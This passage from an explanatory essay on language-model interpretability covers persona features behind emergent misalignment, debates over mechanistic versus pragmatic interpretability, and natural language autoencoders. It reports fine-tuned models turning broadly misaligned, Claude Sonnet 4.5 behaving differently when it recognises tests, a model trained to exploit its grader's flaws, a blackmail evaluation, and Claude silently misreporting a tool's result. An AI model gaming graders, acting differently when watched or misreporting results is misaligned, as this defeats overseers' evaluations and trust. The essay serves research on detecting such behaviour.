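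To find out what had changed, they used model diffing, which here meant running an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour. They selected the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

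The latent most effective at controlling misalignment represented a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. But nine other latents had increased more in activity and were less effective at controlling misalignment, so the features that change most with a behaviour may not be the ones that contribute most to causing it.

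OpenAI has since tried choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output. This method compares aligned and misaligned completions from a single model, then uses steering as a separate check. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Both approaches look downstream of a feature to judge whether it causes a behaviour or only indicates it.

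The persona result also holds in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%, and steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore strengthen a character that the model learned from such stories before it was trained to be an assistant.

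*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, to answer the objection that researchers can always find some direction that describes a model after it has gone wrong. It compares interventions on these directions with interventions on random groups of the same size. The random controls are important because steering vectors can have effects that nobody would guess from testing them one at a time, as Hewitt found.

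*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as various characters the way it did before. If the characters stayed distinct but the assistant still shifted towards harmful ones, that would show the shift can happen without a collapse.

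So far, the persona features explain why many kinds of bad behaviour appear and disappear together, because one change can control them all. They explain much less about how a persona leads to a particular answer. Steering with the toxic persona makes misaligned answers more likely, but it doesn't show which later features lead the model to suggest a bank robbery rather than a pyramid scheme.

### The argument from complex systems

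Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should expect little from explanations of this kind. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare language models to the weather, living things and minds, which are all complex systems with huge numbers of parts and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists and psychologists begin with higher-level patterns rather than following every molecule or adding up the contributions of neurons.

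A whole can have properties its parts lack, but that isn't enough to support the argument, since the adding and doubling machine has such properties too. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger point about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

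A complete explanation can be long if it is well organised. Nobody holds all the code of an operating system in mind, but programmers can look up the part they need. The evidence so far that explanations of models can be organised this well is not encouraging. Even in the tiny model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE, the connections that provide 90% of the total helpfulness outnumber the model's parameters.

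Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a simplified account loses rare cases first, and that many of the dangers are in those cases. The scrambled request for malware is a good example, because the attribution graph couldn't show how Haiku had recognised it.

Their last argument is the field's poor record. In image classifiers, some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers randomised layers of the network. One neuron in BERT had a convincing pattern on one dataset and a different pattern on another. Researchers spent months on a single task in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

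*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the field has had practical benefits. One of its examples is that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for another type of language model. That discovery was useful, but it concerns one kind of head and is still far from an account of a whole network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves. But the toxic persona, which researchers found with an SAE, is also a pattern across many neurons. The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone can connect enough useful units to explain a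 model from the bottom up than about whether such units exist.

### Google DeepMind's change of goals

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They list several obstacles:

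- Superposition, especially when it spreads features across layers.
- Behaviour that depends on sampled text, long conversations and the use of tools, which makes the model's algorithms far more complex.
- Dictionary errors that show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair, which makes the results of ablations hard to interpret.
- The cost of training models that are interpretable from the start, which shows no sign of falling enough for the largest models.

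The team now judges its work mainly by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. In its main example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did better than anything from an SAE.

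The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They improved the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but couldn't say what a given level of error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting what might be going on when researchers don't know, but simpler methods are better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers have already chosen.

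These results concern usefulness and don't show that complete explanations are impossible. The team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop pursuing it. A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without explaining it. The vector in the Sonnet tests did change the model's behaviour, but the researchers still had a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised tests.

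Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months, and towards other levels of description. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents that need investigation and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

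### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on sparse models at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within weeks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions all at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands why a fix works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

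DeepMind's team wants measurable progress, and Gao thinks complete explanations can provide it. Researchers can replace activations with predictions based on written explanations, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers must use weaker ones. But the circuits are getting simpler. The explanation of the Mary and John task involved 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's group has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models trained to be sparse. Ten months later, Cammarata claimed that ordinary neurons are already clean, which is another reason for optimism if it holds up.

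One reader objected that nobody could answer any question about a model with certainty, because hidden structure elsewhere might invalidate the answer. The reader had once hoped for explanations that were very robust, if not certain, but thought self-repair made even those difficult in practice. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might correctly explain every small region of the data and still have no explanation for all of it. The attribution graphs suggest this could happen, since prompts that look alike can activate different latents.

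*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the pragmatic approach for judging interpretability tools by a chosen metric, which can reward results at the expense of understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that pragmatic work pays too little attention to compositionality, but also that complete bottom-up accounts may be impossible. It proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One version has to pass everything through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. A later version could use logical formulas instead, which would also record how the concepts are combined. The assistant might then understand the model in more detail than any person could, but people would still have to check its answers.

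### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders take the idea of higher-level description further. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of latents with a few short paragraphs. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, gets an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

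‖h − ĥ‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on readable summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be processing internally while reading a passage. They also penalized the verbalizer if its writing drifted too far. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

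The descriptions can reveal things that no one thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

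Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit a long list of supposed flaws in its grading system, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. SAEs found features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. AI agents given the verbalizer's descriptions could identify that idea without seeing the model's training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model being studied, so it probably inherited some knowledge of the supposed flaws.

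Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit mentioned no particular answer. The result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

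In these edits, the words of a description behave a little like parts that combine, but they aren't fixed parts of the network. A latent has the same direction on every input, so researchers can remove it in many contexts, add its effect to another's or calculate its virtual weights. The word "rabbit" in a description has no fixed direction, because the reconstructor builds a new vector from the whole text each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model runs.

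The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text, and further training didn't reduce their rate. Its claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recur over several tokens. The verbalizer may also infer something that isn't in the activation, and no one can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence.

The method is therefore most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods can test. In one case, a faulty calculator gave Claude 492 for a sum, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph then confirmed that it attended more strongly to this earlier answer than to the tool's result.

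### Behaviour spread over a long output

Most of the mechanisms described so far produce a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A model that writes a long report or runs a series of commands adds each token to the text before choosing the next, so each choice can affect later ones through the text. An attribution graph for one token takes all of the earlier text as given. Explaining a thousand-token answer would therefore require a thousand graphs and an account of how each choice affected the later ones.

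A feature that stays active can explain behaviour that lasts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues added the toxic persona feature at every token and judged whole answers, so their results apply to the character of a long output. In five transcripts where Claude switched languages, the user's supposed language kept appearing in the descriptions long before the switch. But a lasting feature explains a tendency better than a sequence of actions. It could make a model deceptive throughout a task without determining what the model does first or how it adapts when a command fails.

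The computation required is another obstacle. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. To look for signs that Claude recognised a test, they described 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a test about blackmail, this found fewer cases than Claude stated explicitly in its answers, apparently because those statements took up only a small part of long answers. If the relevant tokens make up 1% of a transcript, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time.

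Averaging activations over a turn, which is one side's contribution to a conversation, takes less compute. Der, Kamath and Thompson introduced turn-averaged SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in June 2026. But an average doesn't depend on the order of the activations. A turn in which the model tests its code and then submits it could therefore look much like one in which it submits the code before testing it, unless the individual activations contain information about what came before.
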